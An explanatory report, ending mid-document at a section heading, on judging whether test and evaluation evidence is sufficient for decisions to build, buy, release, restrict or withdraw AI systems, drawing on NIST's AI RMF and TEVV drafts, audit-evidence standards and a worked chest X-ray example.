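# Sufficiency of test and evaluation evidence for governance decisions about AI systems

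## What testing evidence is, and the decisions that rest on it

Test and evaluation evidence is what people learn about an AI system by examining it, before or during use. It may be a score on a fixed set of cases, complaints from trial users, or the log of an attempt to break into the system. Companies, hospitals and public bodies use this evidence to decide whether to build, buy, release or keep using a system, and regulators use it to decide whether to allow these things. The evidence is always incomplete because nobody can run a system on every input it will meet, so decision-makers also have to judge whether they have enough. A hospital that misjudges this may adopt a bad product on too little evidence, or turn away a good one by asking for too much.

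Much of the vocabulary comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). On its web page *SI measurement and evaluation*, which now uses "super intelligence" (SI) for AI of every kind, NIST traces its work in the field back to automated fingerprint identification in the late 1960s. Its main guide for organisations is the voluntary *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), which it is now revising, according to its web page *AI Risk Management Framework*. The AI RMF recommends testing AI systems before deployment and regularly during operation. It calls this family of activities test, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV).

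### The four terms

People use the terms "testing", "evaluation" and "verification" loosely, and sometimes interchangeably. NIST's *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing, Evaluation, Verification* (2025), an outline published that July, is meant to clarify them.

Evaluation is the broad term for determining, in numbers or in words, whether or how far a system meets a set of criteria, provided the evaluator defines the criteria and documents the method. Comparing several software vendors to find the best one for a company's needs is an evaluation.

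Verification checks a system against its specification, as when a developer confirms that a product meets a client's written requirements. Validation checks a system against its intended use, as when an organisation establishes that a system it is buying meets its business needs. According to NIST, validation requires the evaluator to know the use case, the context and the organisation's own requirements. A vendor can therefore verify its product but not validate it for a customer whose working conditions it does not know. A system can also match its specification perfectly and still fail validation because the specification was wrong for the job.

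Testing is one of many methods of evaluation, and it determines one or more measurable characteristics by a strictly specified, repeatable procedure. In NIST's example, evaluators score a system on how many inputs from a specified dataset it answers with the accepted response. User interviews and satisfaction surveys can also be part of an evaluation, but they usually lack the fixed procedure that a test requires.

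Machine-learning engineers use "test" and "validation" in their own way. They call any inputs that a model did not see in training "test data", and the data they use to tune a model during development a "validation set". A good score on a validation set therefore does not mean that anybody has validated the system for a particular use.

The definitions are still provisional. As of 30 July 2026, the NIST project page still listed the TEVV document as an outline, while a companion document on how to describe models and datasets had become a full public draft. NIST intends to pass a finished draft to the committees that write international standards, where the text may change. In August, NIST also requested comments on *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026). The American National Standards Institute's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes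 it as a four-stage method for organisations to build their own evaluations instead of relying on one-size-fits-all tests. The core definitions will probably survive these revisions, since NIST took most of their substance from older international standards on quality management and conformity assessment.

### A worked example

This example and its numbers are invented. A hospital is considering a system that flags chest X-rays showing a collapsed lung, which can be fatal if not treated in time. The vendor's test set has 2,000 images, all from three other hospitals. The system flagged 190 (95%) of the 200 images that show a collapsed lung. Twenty of those 200 came from portable scanners, which staff wheel to the bedside of patients too ill to move, and the system flagged 17 of those 20 (85%). The hospital sees about 200 cases of collapsed lung a year.

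If the vendor's overall miss rate held at the hospital, the system would miss about ten cases a year. But the rate may not hold. In the small group of portable images, the miss rate was 15%, three times the overall rate, so a hospital that uses portable scanners more than the other three did should expect more misses. The example gives no figure for false alarms among the 1,800 images without a collapsed lung, and a real buyer would want one.

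In the vocabulary above, the vendor has run a test. If the vendor's specification required the system to catch 90% of collapsed lungs in those 2,000 images, the result also verifies that the system meets that requirement, but nobody has yet validated the system for this hospital.

This is one of the easier kinds of AI system to test. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), a non-profit that the large AI developers support, used a very similar example in its reply to NIST's outline, a classifier that diagnoses pneumonia from an X-ray. In the Forum's view, it is relatively straightforward to specify what tests such a classifier should undergo, because its inputs and outputs are narrow and its risks are familiar. A general-purpose model accepts almost anything a user types, and developers find it much harder to list in advance what it can do or what might go wrong. The Forum has an interest here, since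 its members build general-purpose models and it was asking for separate guidance on them, but the contrast is hard to dispute. Any problems in judging the evidence for the X-ray system are likely to be worse for a chatbot.

The Frontier Model Forum also asked NIST to distinguish models from systems. A model is the trained component that turns an image into a prediction, while a system is what the customer runs, the model together with other software and safeguards. The system may behave differently from the model alone. The hospital would be buying a system, so if the vendor tested only the model, the 95% score doesn't cover whatever happens between the prediction and the doctor's screen.

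### Who decides what

A governance decision is about whether, and on what terms, an organisation develops, buys, releases, restricts or withdraws an AI system, and someone accountable has to make it. The AI RMF contains all of these decisions, but they are scattered across its text, so the table lists them together with the people NIST assigns them to or who would normally make them.

| Decision | Who takes it | In the X-ray example |
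|---|---|---|
| Start | The developer's management, in a first "go/no-go" once it understands the intended use | The vendor decides to build a detector for collapsed lungs |
| Buy | Staff with financial, legal or policy authority over purchases | The hospital signs the contract or declines it |
| Release | Executive leadership, which takes responsibility for the risks of deployment | The vendor puts the product on sale; the hospital switches it on |
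| Restrict | Management, in response to measurements | The hospital keeps the system off images from portable scanners |
| Withdraw | People who already hold that responsibility under the organisation's procedures | The hospital switches the system off |

The same test result can be enough for one decision and far too little for another. A score of 95% on other hospitals' images might well justify a trial in which doctors read every image as before. It is a weaker reason to let the system decide which images a doctor reads first. The evidence also has to arrive in time for the decision. When a developer decides whether to start a project, there is usually no system to test, so management has to rely on experience with similar systems and what it knows of the setting. For decisions about withdrawal, NIST says that development and deployment should stop in a safe manner if, for example, severe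 harms are occurring or catastrophic risks are present, and should not resume until the organisation can manage the risk.

NIST wrote the AI RMF for organisations that make or use AI. Regulators also make decisions, and these can override the decisions of those organisations. For example, a medical-device authority may be able to keep the X-ray system off the market whatever the hospital thinks of it. Governments also sponsor tests without making the decision themselves. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House finalised a voluntary framework in August 2026 for testing the hacking capabilities of advanced American models. A developer can learn something from the results of voluntary tests, but the scheme alone leaves the release decision with the developer.

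### Three meanings of "threshold"

Many arguments about how much testing is enough go wrong because the parties use "threshold" for different things.

It can mean a pass mark on a metric, which is a rule that turns a system's outputs on a test set into a number. For example, a pass mark might require the system to flag at least 90% of the collapsed lungs in the test set, which the vendor's system does.

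It can also mean a limit on tolerable risk. Suppose the hospital decides that it can accept at most ten missed cases a year. To convert that limit into a pass mark for a test, it needs to know how many cases it sees. With 200 cases a year, ten misses correspond to a detection rate of 95%. A larger hospital with 1,000 cases a year and the same limit would need 99%. So two buyers can agree on how much harm is acceptable and still need different pass marks, and a vendor that advertises a single pass mark for everyone has not accounted for this difference.

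The third meaning is a minimum amount or quality of evidence. The hospital might refuse to consider any score based on fewer than 100 images of collapsed lungs, or on images from scanners unlike its own. A pass mark treats 17 flagged out of 20 the same as 85 flagged out of 100, because both are 85%. The score from the smaller sample is much less certain (its confidence interval, the statistical range around the score, is much wider), so the hospital needs a minimum of evidence to distinguish the two.

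Engineers also use "threshold" to mean the score above which a classifier raises a flag. This is a setting inside the product, like the sensitivity dial on a smoke alarm, not a standard for judging whether the product is good enough.

In the AI RMF, NIST leaves the choice of metrics and their "precise threshold values" to human judgement and sets no minimum number of test cases. It also does not prescribe risk tolerance, meaning how much risk an organisation is ready to bear to reach its aims, but expects each organisation to determine and document its own. NIST still expects a demonstration that a system is safe and that the residual risk, the risk left after measures to reduce it, stays within that tolerance. An organisation that follows the framework must therefore set the risk limit that it later has to show it has met.

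### How auditors judge whether evidence is enough

Financial auditors have an established vocabulary for the third kind of threshold. An auditor cannot check every transaction of a large company but must still give an opinion on the accounts as a whole. The international standard on audit evidence is ISA 500, from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB). Countries adopt it with small changes, and a recent adoption is the New Zealand External Reporting Board's *International Standard on Auditing (New Zealand) 500, Audit Evidence* (2026).

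Under this standard, auditors must obtain "sufficient appropriate audit evidence". Sufficiency measures the quantity of evidence, and appropriateness measures its quality, which consists of relevance (whether the evidence bears on the conclusion) and reliability (whether the auditor can trust it). Auditors are likely to need more evidence when they assess a higher risk that the accounts contain a serious misstatement, and may need less when the evidence is better. But obtaining more evidence "may not compensate for its poor quality". The goal is to reduce the chance of a wrong opinion on misstated accounts to an acceptably low level. Whether the auditor has done so is "a matter of professional judgement", and the profession has set no numerical threshold.

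Several of the detailed auditing rules apply to AI with little change. According to the External Reporting Board, asking the company's staff is ordinarily not enough to establish that the accounts are free of serious misstatement, and a hospital should take the same view of a vendor's assurances. When auditors use information that the company itself produced, they must evaluate whether it is reliable, precise and detailed enough for their purpose. Evidence includes information that contradicts management as well as information that supports it. A refusal to provide information is also evidence, so the hospital should take note if the vendor declines to break its results down by scanner.

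The wording is due to change. On 5 August 2026 the IAASB (2026) released a proposed revision of ISA 500 for comment until 15 December. The board aims to finish it in the last quarter of 2027 (IAASB, *Summary Work Plan for 2024-2027*, 2026). The revision would apply to accounting periods that begin about 18 months after approval, according to *IAASB Proposed International Standards on Audit Evidence & Risk Response* (2026) from the AUASB, Australia's standard-setter. On that timetable, the present text will apply to accounting periods that begin before about the middle of 2029.

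The proposals keep the basic scheme but make it stricter. Auditors would have to evaluate relevance and reliability, not just "consider" them as they must now. The AUASB lists five attributes of reliable information in the new text: accuracy, completeness, authenticity, absence of bias and credibility. Auditors would pick the ones that matter in the circumstances rather than work through them as a checklist. The proposals also state that information becomes audit evidence only after the auditor has applied audit procedures to it. On that view, the vendor's 95% is only information until the hospital has done some work to check it.

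The comparison with auditing is imperfect. Auditors draw their samples from the same accounts on which they give an opinion, and accounting rules define a correct entry. The hospital has a sample of other hospitals' patients and must work out for itself what counts as good enough. Auditors also use "sufficiency" to refer only to the quantity of evidence, whereas for governance decisions it covers quality as well. In that wider sense, test evidence is sufficient when it is strong enough to justify a particular decision, given the consequences of being wrong.

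The auditors' distinction still helps identify what is missing. The hospital has 200 images of collapsed lungs, but only 20 are from portable scanners, so the quantity is too small for those scanners. All 200 come from other hospitals, which casts doubt on their relevance. The vendor tested its own product, so the hospital has reason to examine reliability closely. If the vendor offered another 2,000 images from the same three hospitals, the hospital would learn more about how the system performs there, but not much more about how it would perform on its own wards.

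## Where testing falls in the life of an AI system

A test result describes a system at one moment. Decisions based on it often come later, when other people may be using the system in another place. To judge what the vendor's 95% in the X-ray example supports, the hospital needs to know at which stage the vendor ran the test and which tests belong before and after it. NIST's AI RMF roughly outlines those stages.

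### The four functions

The central chapter of the framework, NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), divides the work of managing AI risk into four functions: Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. NIST lists 72 numbered outcomes under these functions, such as MANAGE 1.1, for organisations to achieve. An organisation may carry out the functions in any order and choose only some of the outcomes. NIST expects most users to set up Govern, start on Map, continue with Measure or Manage, and go back as they learn more.

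Govern covers what an organisation arranges before it tests any particular system: who is responsible for what, how much risk management a system needs, and how often someone reviews it. These arrangements determine who receives a bad test result and whether that person can act on it.

In Map, the organisation describes the intended use, the people it affects and the likely consequences of errors. It also plans its evidence, including how it will design experiments and whether the available data represent the setting. By the end of Map it should know enough for an initial "go/no-go" decision on whether to design, develop or deploy the system. The hospital already has a finished product to assess at this stage, which the X-ray vendor did not, so it can use the vendor's results in its first decision if it keeps in mind that they come from a different setting.

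Most testing happens in the Measure function, both before deployment and in operation. NIST asks organisations to start with the most significant risks and to record any that they will not or cannot measure. The results should come from conditions similar to those in which the system will run. Organisations should also check whether their tests and metrics are effective (MEASURE 2.13), which is easy to forget once a test becomes routine.

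In the Manage function, the organisation uses the evidence to determine whether the system achieves its intended purposes and stated objectives, and whether development or deployment should proceed (MANAGE 1.1). Whether a system achieves its purpose is a question of validation, not verification. NIST also tells organisations to consider viable alternatives that do not use AI, so even if the system achieves its purpose, the hospital might decide to pay for another radiologist at night instead.

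Since the framework's functions can be performed in any order and its outcomes are optional, a company could reach MANAGE 1.1 having done very little of Measure and still claim to use the framework. A buyer therefore learns little about testing from a vendor's statement that it follows the AI RMF. The buyer would learn more by asking what test results the vendor's managers had when they approved the release, and how old those results were.

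### From design to operation

Appendix A of the framework, NIST's *Descriptions of AI Actor Tasks*, is more specific about timing. It lists TEVV tasks for design and data, for development, for deployment and for operation.

At the design stage there is no model to score, so evaluators check whether the planned design, data and measurements suit the setting in which the system will work. The X-ray vendor might assume, for example, that portable scanners produce about a tenth of all images that show a collapsed lung. A few calls to hospitals would show whether this is realistic, and a mistake is easy to correct at this point. EPIC's *Framing the Risk Management Framework*, a guide from a US privacy advocacy group, lists actions that NIST suggests for this work, including regular communication with outside stakeholders about whether the design and deployment assumptions are valid. Such checks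 can show that a project is designed for a real setting, but not that any model will work there.

NIST also places planning for later tests in the design stage. This is useful because a team that chooses its test after seeing how the model behaves can choose one that the model will pass.

For the development stage, NIST lists model validation and assessment. In practice, developers compare versions of the model and score them on data that they kept out of training. A good score shows that the model has learned something that carries over to new images of the same sort, but not how well it will do on images from other hospitals, inside other software, or with tired doctors who have 60 more images to read. The vendor's 95% comes from this stage, unless the vendor tested the complete product.

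At deployment, testers examine the installed system. NIST's list for this stage includes integration with existing systems and processes, recalibration, user experience and legal compliance. The people in charge of deployment usually run a pilot. A hospital, for example, can discover only at this stage that alerts appear in a window the night staff never open. A successful pilot shows that the system works in that place with those people. Pilots are usually short, though, so rare failures and slow changes often go unnoticed until later.

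During operation, NIST expects monitoring, further testing, recalibration by subject experts, tracking of errors and incidents, and some form of redress for people harmed by the system. This stage supplies the most realistic evidence, but changes to the system can make earlier evidence outdated. If the vendor updates the model, for example, the hospital has a partly new system, and some of the development and deployment results no longer describe it.

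NIST warns that measurements taken early in an AI system's lifecycle may differ from later ones, and that laboratory results may differ from the risks that emerge in real use. When they differ, the later result usually bears more directly on the decision but often rests on fewer cases. A pilot with 50 collapsed lungs is more relevant to the hospital than the vendor's test with 200, but it is less precise, so neither result simply replaces the other.

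### Keeping the checkers apart from the testers

In Appendix A, NIST adds that the people who carry out verification and validation should ideally be different from those who test and evaluate. It gives no reason there, but says in the chapter on the four functions that independent review can make testing more effective and reduce internal biases and conflicts of interest. The people who ran a test chose its cases and metric, and tend to find their own choices reasonable. Someone new to the results is more likely to ask why only 20 of the 200 cases of collapsed lung were imaged on portable scanners.

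NIST is inconsistent about how separate a system's testers should be from its developers. A note to a diagram in NIST's *Audience* (2023), the chapter on the framework's intended readers, separates those who build and use a model from those who verify and validate it, and calls this a best practice. The less demanding MEASURE 1.3 is satisfied if regular assessments involve either independent assessors or internal experts who were not front-line developers of the system.

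The vocabulary has also shifted since 2023. In its 2025 outline, NIST treats verification and validation as types of evaluation, so it is hard to see how an organisation could assign "evaluation" to one team and "validation" to another. A workable reading is that the people who produce the scores should not also decide whether they meet the requirement.

A small company may not have enough staff for this, and the word "ideally" allows for exceptions. The company can still ask someone outside the project to write down the requirement before the test runs. Validation by the customer provides more separation, since the customer has no stake in the product's success, at least before paying for it.

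### TEVV-Athlon

A hospital that knows a deployment test is due still has to decide what to test. NIST intends its draft TEVV-Athlon framework (AI 200-2, August 2026) to help organisations work that out for themselves. Marks (2026), in *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist*, lists its four stages. The organisation states its objectives and arranges the evaluation around them ("articulate and organize"), decides what to measure and how ("define and construct"), runs the measurements ("apply and measure"), and interprets the results for the decision at hand ("synthesize and interrogate").

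This method produces an assessment that NIST calls a TEVV-Athlon. The name suggests a decathlon, in which no single event decides the winner. In its abstract, NIST says that Events and Tools produce data on Blocks, which relate to the concepts the organisation wants to measure. The University of Maryland, Baltimore County (UMBC, 2026) describes Blocks as "measurement domains".

The hospital's objective is to treat patients with a collapsed lung sooner while missing no more than ten cases a year. Taking the method's terms in their ordinary sense, the Blocks could be detection on portable images, false alarms, and doctors' response times. One Event could be a test on images from the hospital's own archive, and another could be a month in which the system runs in the background and nobody sees its alerts. A third Event would have to show the alerts to doctors so that the hospital could measure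 how quickly they respond. The Tools would include software that compares the system's flags with the radiologists' reports, and a questionnaire for the doctors.

In the last stage, the hospital might find that detection is good on fixed scanners and uncertain on portable ones, and that doctors have begun to ignore the alerts. These results suggest restricting the release and changing how the alerts appear. Averaging them would be of little use.

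Marks, an adviser on governance and risk, likes that there is no standard list of tests. He worries that organisations become good at showing that they completed an assessment without showing that they assessed the right risk. He points to the draft's discussion of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. A vendor that tunes its product to a well-known benchmark may raise the score without improving the product for any hospital. According to Marks, this is why NIST recommends several complementary kinds of evaluation and stresses real-world testing.

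If every hospital designs its own assessment, the results will be hard to compare, and a vendor that designs its own can build it around the product's strengths. A method that starts from the organisation's objectives also works only if the organisation can state them precisely, which a small hospital with no evaluation staff may find harder than following a list. Marks grants that auditors, executives and regulators reasonably want consistency. A common core of tests for each type of product, with local additions, would probably serve most buyers better than complete freedom.

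### Where NIST's drafts stand

Version 1.0 of the AI RMF remains current while NIST revises it. In 2023, NIST planned to review it with formal outside input no later than 2028. But according to a notice now posted above NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023), the White House used its AI Action Plan of July 2025 to tell NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change.

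These instructions clearly affect GOVERN 3, which is about workforce diversity, and perhaps MEASURE 2.12, which is about environmental impact, but not the outcomes that determine when to test. An organisation that plans its tests around version 1.0 should not have to start again unless NIST changes more than the White House asked for. The framework has also kept its name so far. NIST's topic page *Super intelligence* (2017), last changed on 30 September 2026, still lists the "AI Risk Management Framework".

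NIST is also extending the framework to particular sectors. In April 2026, it released a concept note for a critical infrastructure profile, which will point operators to specific risk management practices.

The standard on TEVV is much less advanced and was still an outline at the end of July 2026. NIST has to write a full draft and revise it in response to comments before it can submit the standard to a standards body. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, reports that a task group in NIST's AI Consortium, which NIST reorganised in May 2026, will work on the draft.

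After that, the text must go through a US committee called INCITS/AI before it reaches the international subcommittee on AI standards, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, and either could decline to take it up. Even a finished standard would not list required tests, because NIST considers the field too changeable for that and is aiming for a general framework. Anyone with a decision to make in 2027 would do better not to wait for it.

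Comments on the TEVV-Athlon draft closed on 6 October 2026. Its stages and terms may still change.

### Test timing under other rules

Many organisations also work under rules with more force than NIST's voluntary framework. ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) is the international standard for AI management systems, and an organisation can obtain a certificate of compliance with it. The standard includes controls under which the organisation specifies how to verify and validate its AI systems, ensures they meet its requirements before deployment, and monitors them in operation. The organisation must also repeat its risk assessments at planned intervals, which it chooses, and when significant changes occur. Because the certificate covers this management process, it shows that a vendor has a testing procedure, but a buyer still needs to see the test results.

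The White House's Office of Management and Budget set stricter terms for federal agencies' use of "high-impact" AI in its memo M-25-21 of April 2025. High-impact systems are those whose output is a principal basis for decisions with serious effects on people's rights or safety. The X-ray system in a veterans' hospital would probably qualify. Before deploying such a system, an agency has to test it in a way that reflects expected real-world outcomes and complete an impact assessment. It then has to monitor the system in use. An agency without access to the vendor's model or data has to test the system another way, such as by sending it the agency's own inputs and observing the outputs. The memo gave agencies a year to comply and required them to stop using high-impact systems that did not meet the requirements by then, although it allows waivers.

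The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US regulator of medical devices, reviews evidence before a product goes on sale but also oversees the product throughout its life. Its most distinctive tool is the predetermined change control plan, on which it issued final guidance in December 2024. In the plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make after release, the tests that each changed version must pass, and the risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. The X-ray vendor could use one to retrain its model on more portable images, and the FDA would approve the pass mark before the retrained version existed.

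These rules all call for testing both before and after release. They differ more in what happens when the tests are missing. A federal agency may have to switch the system off, the FDA can keep a product off the market, and a certified company may lose its certificate, while the AI RMF has no penalty.

### Testing only at the release gate

Some organisations nevertheless do nearly all their testing just before release, which is too late for some problems. Suppose the X-ray vendor discovers a week before launch that it has too few portable images. It has to collect more, perhaps retrain the model and test again, and its managers will be tempted to call the gap a known limitation and launch anyway. Evaluators checking the data at the design stage would have found the gap when it was easy to fix.

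A single test before deployment also comes too early to catch other problems. NIST notes that evaluators generally consider their results valid only for a limited time, and that this is particularly true for AI because a system's surroundings change and some systems change as they learn.

The X-ray example shows how large the effect can be. The vendor's system missed 7 of the 180 collapsed lungs that did not come from portable scanners (about 4%), and 3 of the 20 that did (15%). If the hospital's 200 cases a year have the same mix, it can expect ten misses, which is exactly its limit. Now suppose that it opens a new intensive care unit, and the share of cases from portable scanners rises from 10% to 40%. The expected number of misses is then about 5 among the 120 other cases and 12 among the 80 portable ones, or 17 a year in total. The software has not changed, and the release test was correct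 when the vendor ran it. (The 15% rests on only 20 images, so the real increase could be much smaller or larger.)

Security is another reason to keep testing. In June 2026, NIST (2026) announced a mathematical proof that supports having organisations continuously monitor and update their AI systems. The proof extends to AI the logic of Gödel's incompleteness theorems, which showed that any consistent set of rules rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. The proof concerns security, not diagnostic accuracy, but it counts against treating any release test as final.

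Repeated testing costs money, and in medicine it takes the time of the doctors who have to establish the right answers. A product that never changes, in a setting that hardly changes, may need only an occasional check. But the hospital cannot know that its setting is stable without checking, and counting portable images each month would cost almost nothing.

### Reusing the developer's model tests

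Organisations also commonly treat a developer's tests of a model as evidence about the system they have built or bought, which is understandable because the developer has more data and expertise. However, NIST observes that the developer is unlikely to know how customers will use its model, and that end users, who know the context, lack the developer's technical insight. It adds that developers and end users may measure risk differently, and that the developer may not disclose how it measures risk.

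The parts around the model can lower the system's performance even when the model's score is accurate. If the software that passes images to the X-ray model fails to forward 2% of them, four of the hospital's 200 collapsed lungs a year would never reach the model. The model would miss 5% of the other 196, or about ten. The hospital would then have about 14 missed cases, four more than expected from the model's score, and the vendor's test of the model could not have revealed the difference.

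With a chatbot, the gap is usually wider. A hospital that builds an assistant for patients on a general-purpose model adds its own instructions, its own documents and perhaps a filter for dangerous advice. The developer tested the model without these, so the model's scores on medical exam questions are weak evidence of whether the assistant will repeat outdated advice from a leaflet to a patient.

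Developers' tests can still help a customer rule out a product at little cost, because a model that does badly under favourable conditions is unlikely to do well in a busy hospital. The customer also has to rely on the developer or an outside laboratory for tests it lacks the means to run, such as an expert search for ways to make a model give dangerous information. It can then focus its own tests on what it has added or changed.

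### The X-ray file

The hospital can now sort the evidence in the vendor's file by stage of the system's life. The table compares the evidence the hospital has with the evidence it would want before switching the system on.

| Stage | What the hospital has | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Design and data | The number of source hospitals and images, and the number of collapsed lungs on portable scanners | The vendor's reasons for choosing these hospitals, and a comparison with its own patients and scanners |
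| Development | 190 of 200 collapsed lungs flagged, including 17 of 20 from portable scanners | The false alarms among the other 1,800 images |
| Deployment | Nothing | A test with its own scanners, software and doctors |
| Operation | Nothing | Error reports from existing customers, and a plan for its own monitoring |

Under the AI RMF, the hospital has enough evidence for the go/no-go decision at the end of Map, if "go" means further testing. It does not yet have enough for MANAGE 1.1, because it has no evidence from its own site.

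The obvious next step is a three-month pilot, which would be long enough to show whether the alerts reach the right screen. A pilot alone would not fill the gap, because the hospital would see only about 50 collapsed lungs in that time, perhaps five of them on portable scanners. That is far too few to measure the miss rate on portable images.

The hospital can find more cases in its archive. Two years of X-rays show about 400 collapsed lungs, twice as many as the vendor's test set, and all are from the hospital's own scanners and patients. The hospital could run the system on those images before any patient depends on it, then use the pilot to test the software connections and how doctors respond to the system.

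## Reading the test record and who produced it

The hospital plans to run the X-ray system on its own archive, but it can also learn more from the vendor's earlier test. How much more depends on what the vendor documented. In MEASURE 2.1, NIST asks organisations to document their test sets, metrics and details of the tools they used. According to the *Measure* page of NIST's online AI RMF Playbook, this documentation makes tests repeatable and consistent and can improve decisions about risk.

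### What a record is good for

A description of the test set lets an outsider repeat the test, or at least build a similar one. For the X-ray system, the description should cover where the 2,000 images came from, how the vendor chose them, and how it determined which ones show a collapsed lung. Details of the tools also matter, because if the hospital installs the product with a different threshold for raising a flag, it may not get 95% even on the vendor's own images.

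A reader who has the metric and the counts behind it can trace a claim to its source. For example, a vendor might claim in a brochure that its product finds 95% of collapsed lungs. A hospital considering the product can trace that figure to a test in which it flagged 190 of 200 images of collapsed lungs from three hospitals, which supports a much narrower claim.

To compare two products, a buyer needs the same information about both. Suppose a competitor advertises 97% but left small collapses, which are harder to see, out of its test set. Suppose the first vendor's system flagged 32 of 40 small collapses and 158 of 160 larger ones. Its rate on the larger collapses is then about 99%, so the product with the lower advertised score did better on the kind of case that both vendors tested.

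A full list of metrics also makes omissions easier to spot. In the Playbook, NIST suggests recording the metrics an organisation considered but did not use, and its criteria for choosing the others. This is a good defence against a vendor that computes several metrics and advertises only the most flattering.

### What NIST asks for beyond a record

A company can satisfy MEASURE 2.1 with paperwork alone. Other outcomes in the same part of the framework require it to demonstrate something.

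The MEASURE 2.3 outcome calls for results from realistic conditions. NIST warns that tests confined to a dataset can only predict real-world effects, and suggests documenting every difference between the test setting and the real one. MEASURE 2.5 requires demonstrating that the system is valid and reliable, and documenting how far the results carry over to new conditions.

For safety, MEASURE 2.6 requires the organisation to keep residual risk within its tolerance and to show that the system can fail safely, particularly when someone uses it beyond what it can handle. If the X-ray system receives a picture of a knee, for example, it should return an error and not report a healthy chest. MEASURE 2.13 requires the organisation to check its own tests and metrics and document that check.

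These extra demands are necessary because a complete record can describe a poor test. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung by inserting a tube into the chest, and the tube shows up on later X-rays. Suppose 150 of the vendor's 200 cases already had a tube. A system that had learned to detect tubes could score well on those 150 and still miss the untreated patients the hospital wants to find. The vendor could document every image, metric and software version correctly without noticing the problem.

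In *What Did We Actually Measure?*, Batalis (2026), a researcher at the think tank CSET, draws on a habit from scientific reading groups and recommends asking what the researchers measured and what claims the measurement supports. A good record is enough to answer the first question, but the second takes judgement, including about whether the metric fits the decision.

### The fields of a usable record

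MEASURE 2.1 is a single sentence, so anyone writing or reading a test record needs more detail. Three recent guides and one law can help, though they differ in scope.

NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduces NIST AI 800-2, a draft guide for technical staff who test language models on automatically graded benchmarks (standard sets of tasks). The draft covers choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. NIST published it in January 2026 and took comments until the end of March. NIST does not seem to have issued a final version since.

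*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* built on that draft in July 2026. It is a best-practice document for third-party evaluators from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine governments and the European Union, and it gives more detail on what to write down. It recommends that evaluators state their purpose before they run anything and define precisely what they are measuring, including what they leave out. They should also document what each benchmark claims to measure and how accurate that claim is. If they adjust the prompts or scoring during the evaluation, they should record what they changed, why, and how it affected the results. If software grades the answers, they should check its grades against human judgements on a representative sample. The document does not cover how to interpret the results.

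NIST's documentation draft, also from July 2026, has a broader audience. Amironesei and Dunietz (2026), in *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation*, offer templates for describing datasets and models to the public that list the fields a description should or could include. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial “Zero Draft” for AI Documentation* (2026) notes that such templates are especially useful to organisations without the resources to write their own.

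The templates do not cover whole systems. NIST had considered including them, but its *Extended Outline* (2025) proposed narrowing the scope to datasets and models. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a US advocacy group, objects that many of the most significant risks come from the way components interact, according to CADE's *The Center for Democracy & Technology calls for stronger system-level guidance*. This is a serious gap for a buyer, because the X-ray vendor could complete both templates without mentioning the software that passes images to the model. However, a narrower standard is easier to finish, and NIST says it adjusted its scopes to avoid overlap with existing standards projects.

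The EU's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to draw up technical documentation before putting the system on the market. Under Annex IV, the documentation must include the test procedures, the main characteristics of the test data, the metrics for accuracy and robustness, and test logs and reports that the responsible people have dated and signed. Providers must also explain why their performance metrics are appropriate for the system. This documentation is for regulators, but a buyer is entitled to the instructions for use, which state the system's accuracy in much less detail.

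The table combines these documents, and NIST's suggestions in the Playbook, into ten fields that would suit almost any test.

| Field | What to record | What a reader can then check |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The claim or decision the test should inform, written down beforehand | Whether somebody is reusing an old test for a new purpose |
| Subject | A precise definition of what the test measures, with any exclusions | Whether "collapsed lung" includes small collapses |
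| System | Version, settings and active safeguards | Whether the tested product is the one on sale |
| Test set | Source, size, selection, origin of the correct answers, and overlap with training data | Whether the cases are new to the system and resemble the reader's own |
| Procedure | Steps, tools and number of runs | Whether another team could repeat the test |
| Scoring | Metrics, grader, and checks on the grader | Whether a different grader would agree |
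| Results | Counts, subgroups, margins of error, and unflattering metrics | Whether the headline figure hides a weak spot |
| Changes | Each adjustment during testing, with its reason and effect | Whether the testers kept adjusting until the system passed |
| Limits | Differences from real use, and risks left unmeasured | How far the result carries over |
| Responsibility | Who ran the test, who paid, when, and who signed | Whether the tester had a stake, and whether the result is out of date |

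The wording of a prompt can change a language model's score, so the test procedure needs particular care. The International Network recommends scoring every model's outputs in the same way, but allows evaluators to adapt the prompts to each model to find the best it can do. Giving two chatbots the same prompt measures something different from giving each one the prompt that suits it. Readers can't tell which test the evaluators ran unless the record includes the prompts.

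### How much developers publish

Published records fall far short of this list. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a project that gathers public test results for AI models into a common format, found 49,865 combinations of a model and a benchmark. Only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of them, so a reader can check only about 900 against a second report.

For 180 combinations, both the developer and an outside evaluator had published results. The outside evaluators had filled in an average of 16.6% of the basic fields needed to reproduce the test, while the developers had filled in 0.0%. Across 635 benchmarks, the median record was 10.7% complete.

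Some of the gap may come from how the project collected its data. It drew partly on evaluation software, which usually saves its settings, and partly on leaderboards, which often show little more than a score. As *Evaluation Cards* also notes, a blank field means only that the information is missing from the public record, so the developer may still have it. But these reasons are unlikely to fully explain an average of zero, and the outsiders' record isn't good either.

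Another cause is that developers have been using documents designed for other purposes. *EvalCards* (2025), a separate proposal despite the similar name, examined the documents they usually use. Model cards, the summaries that developers publish with a model, have no dedicated place for safety evaluations. Datasheets describe a dataset, not the models people test on it. FactSheets describe a whole AI service, so they need adapting before a reader can separate evidence about the model from evidence about the rest of the service. NIST recommends model cards and datasheets in the Playbook as examples of good practice for MEASURE 2.1, so a developer could follow that advice and still leave out much of what a reader needs.

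As a buyer, the hospital is in a better position than the public because it can ask for the missing fields before it signs the contract, under a confidentiality agreement if the vendor insists.

### Who ran the test

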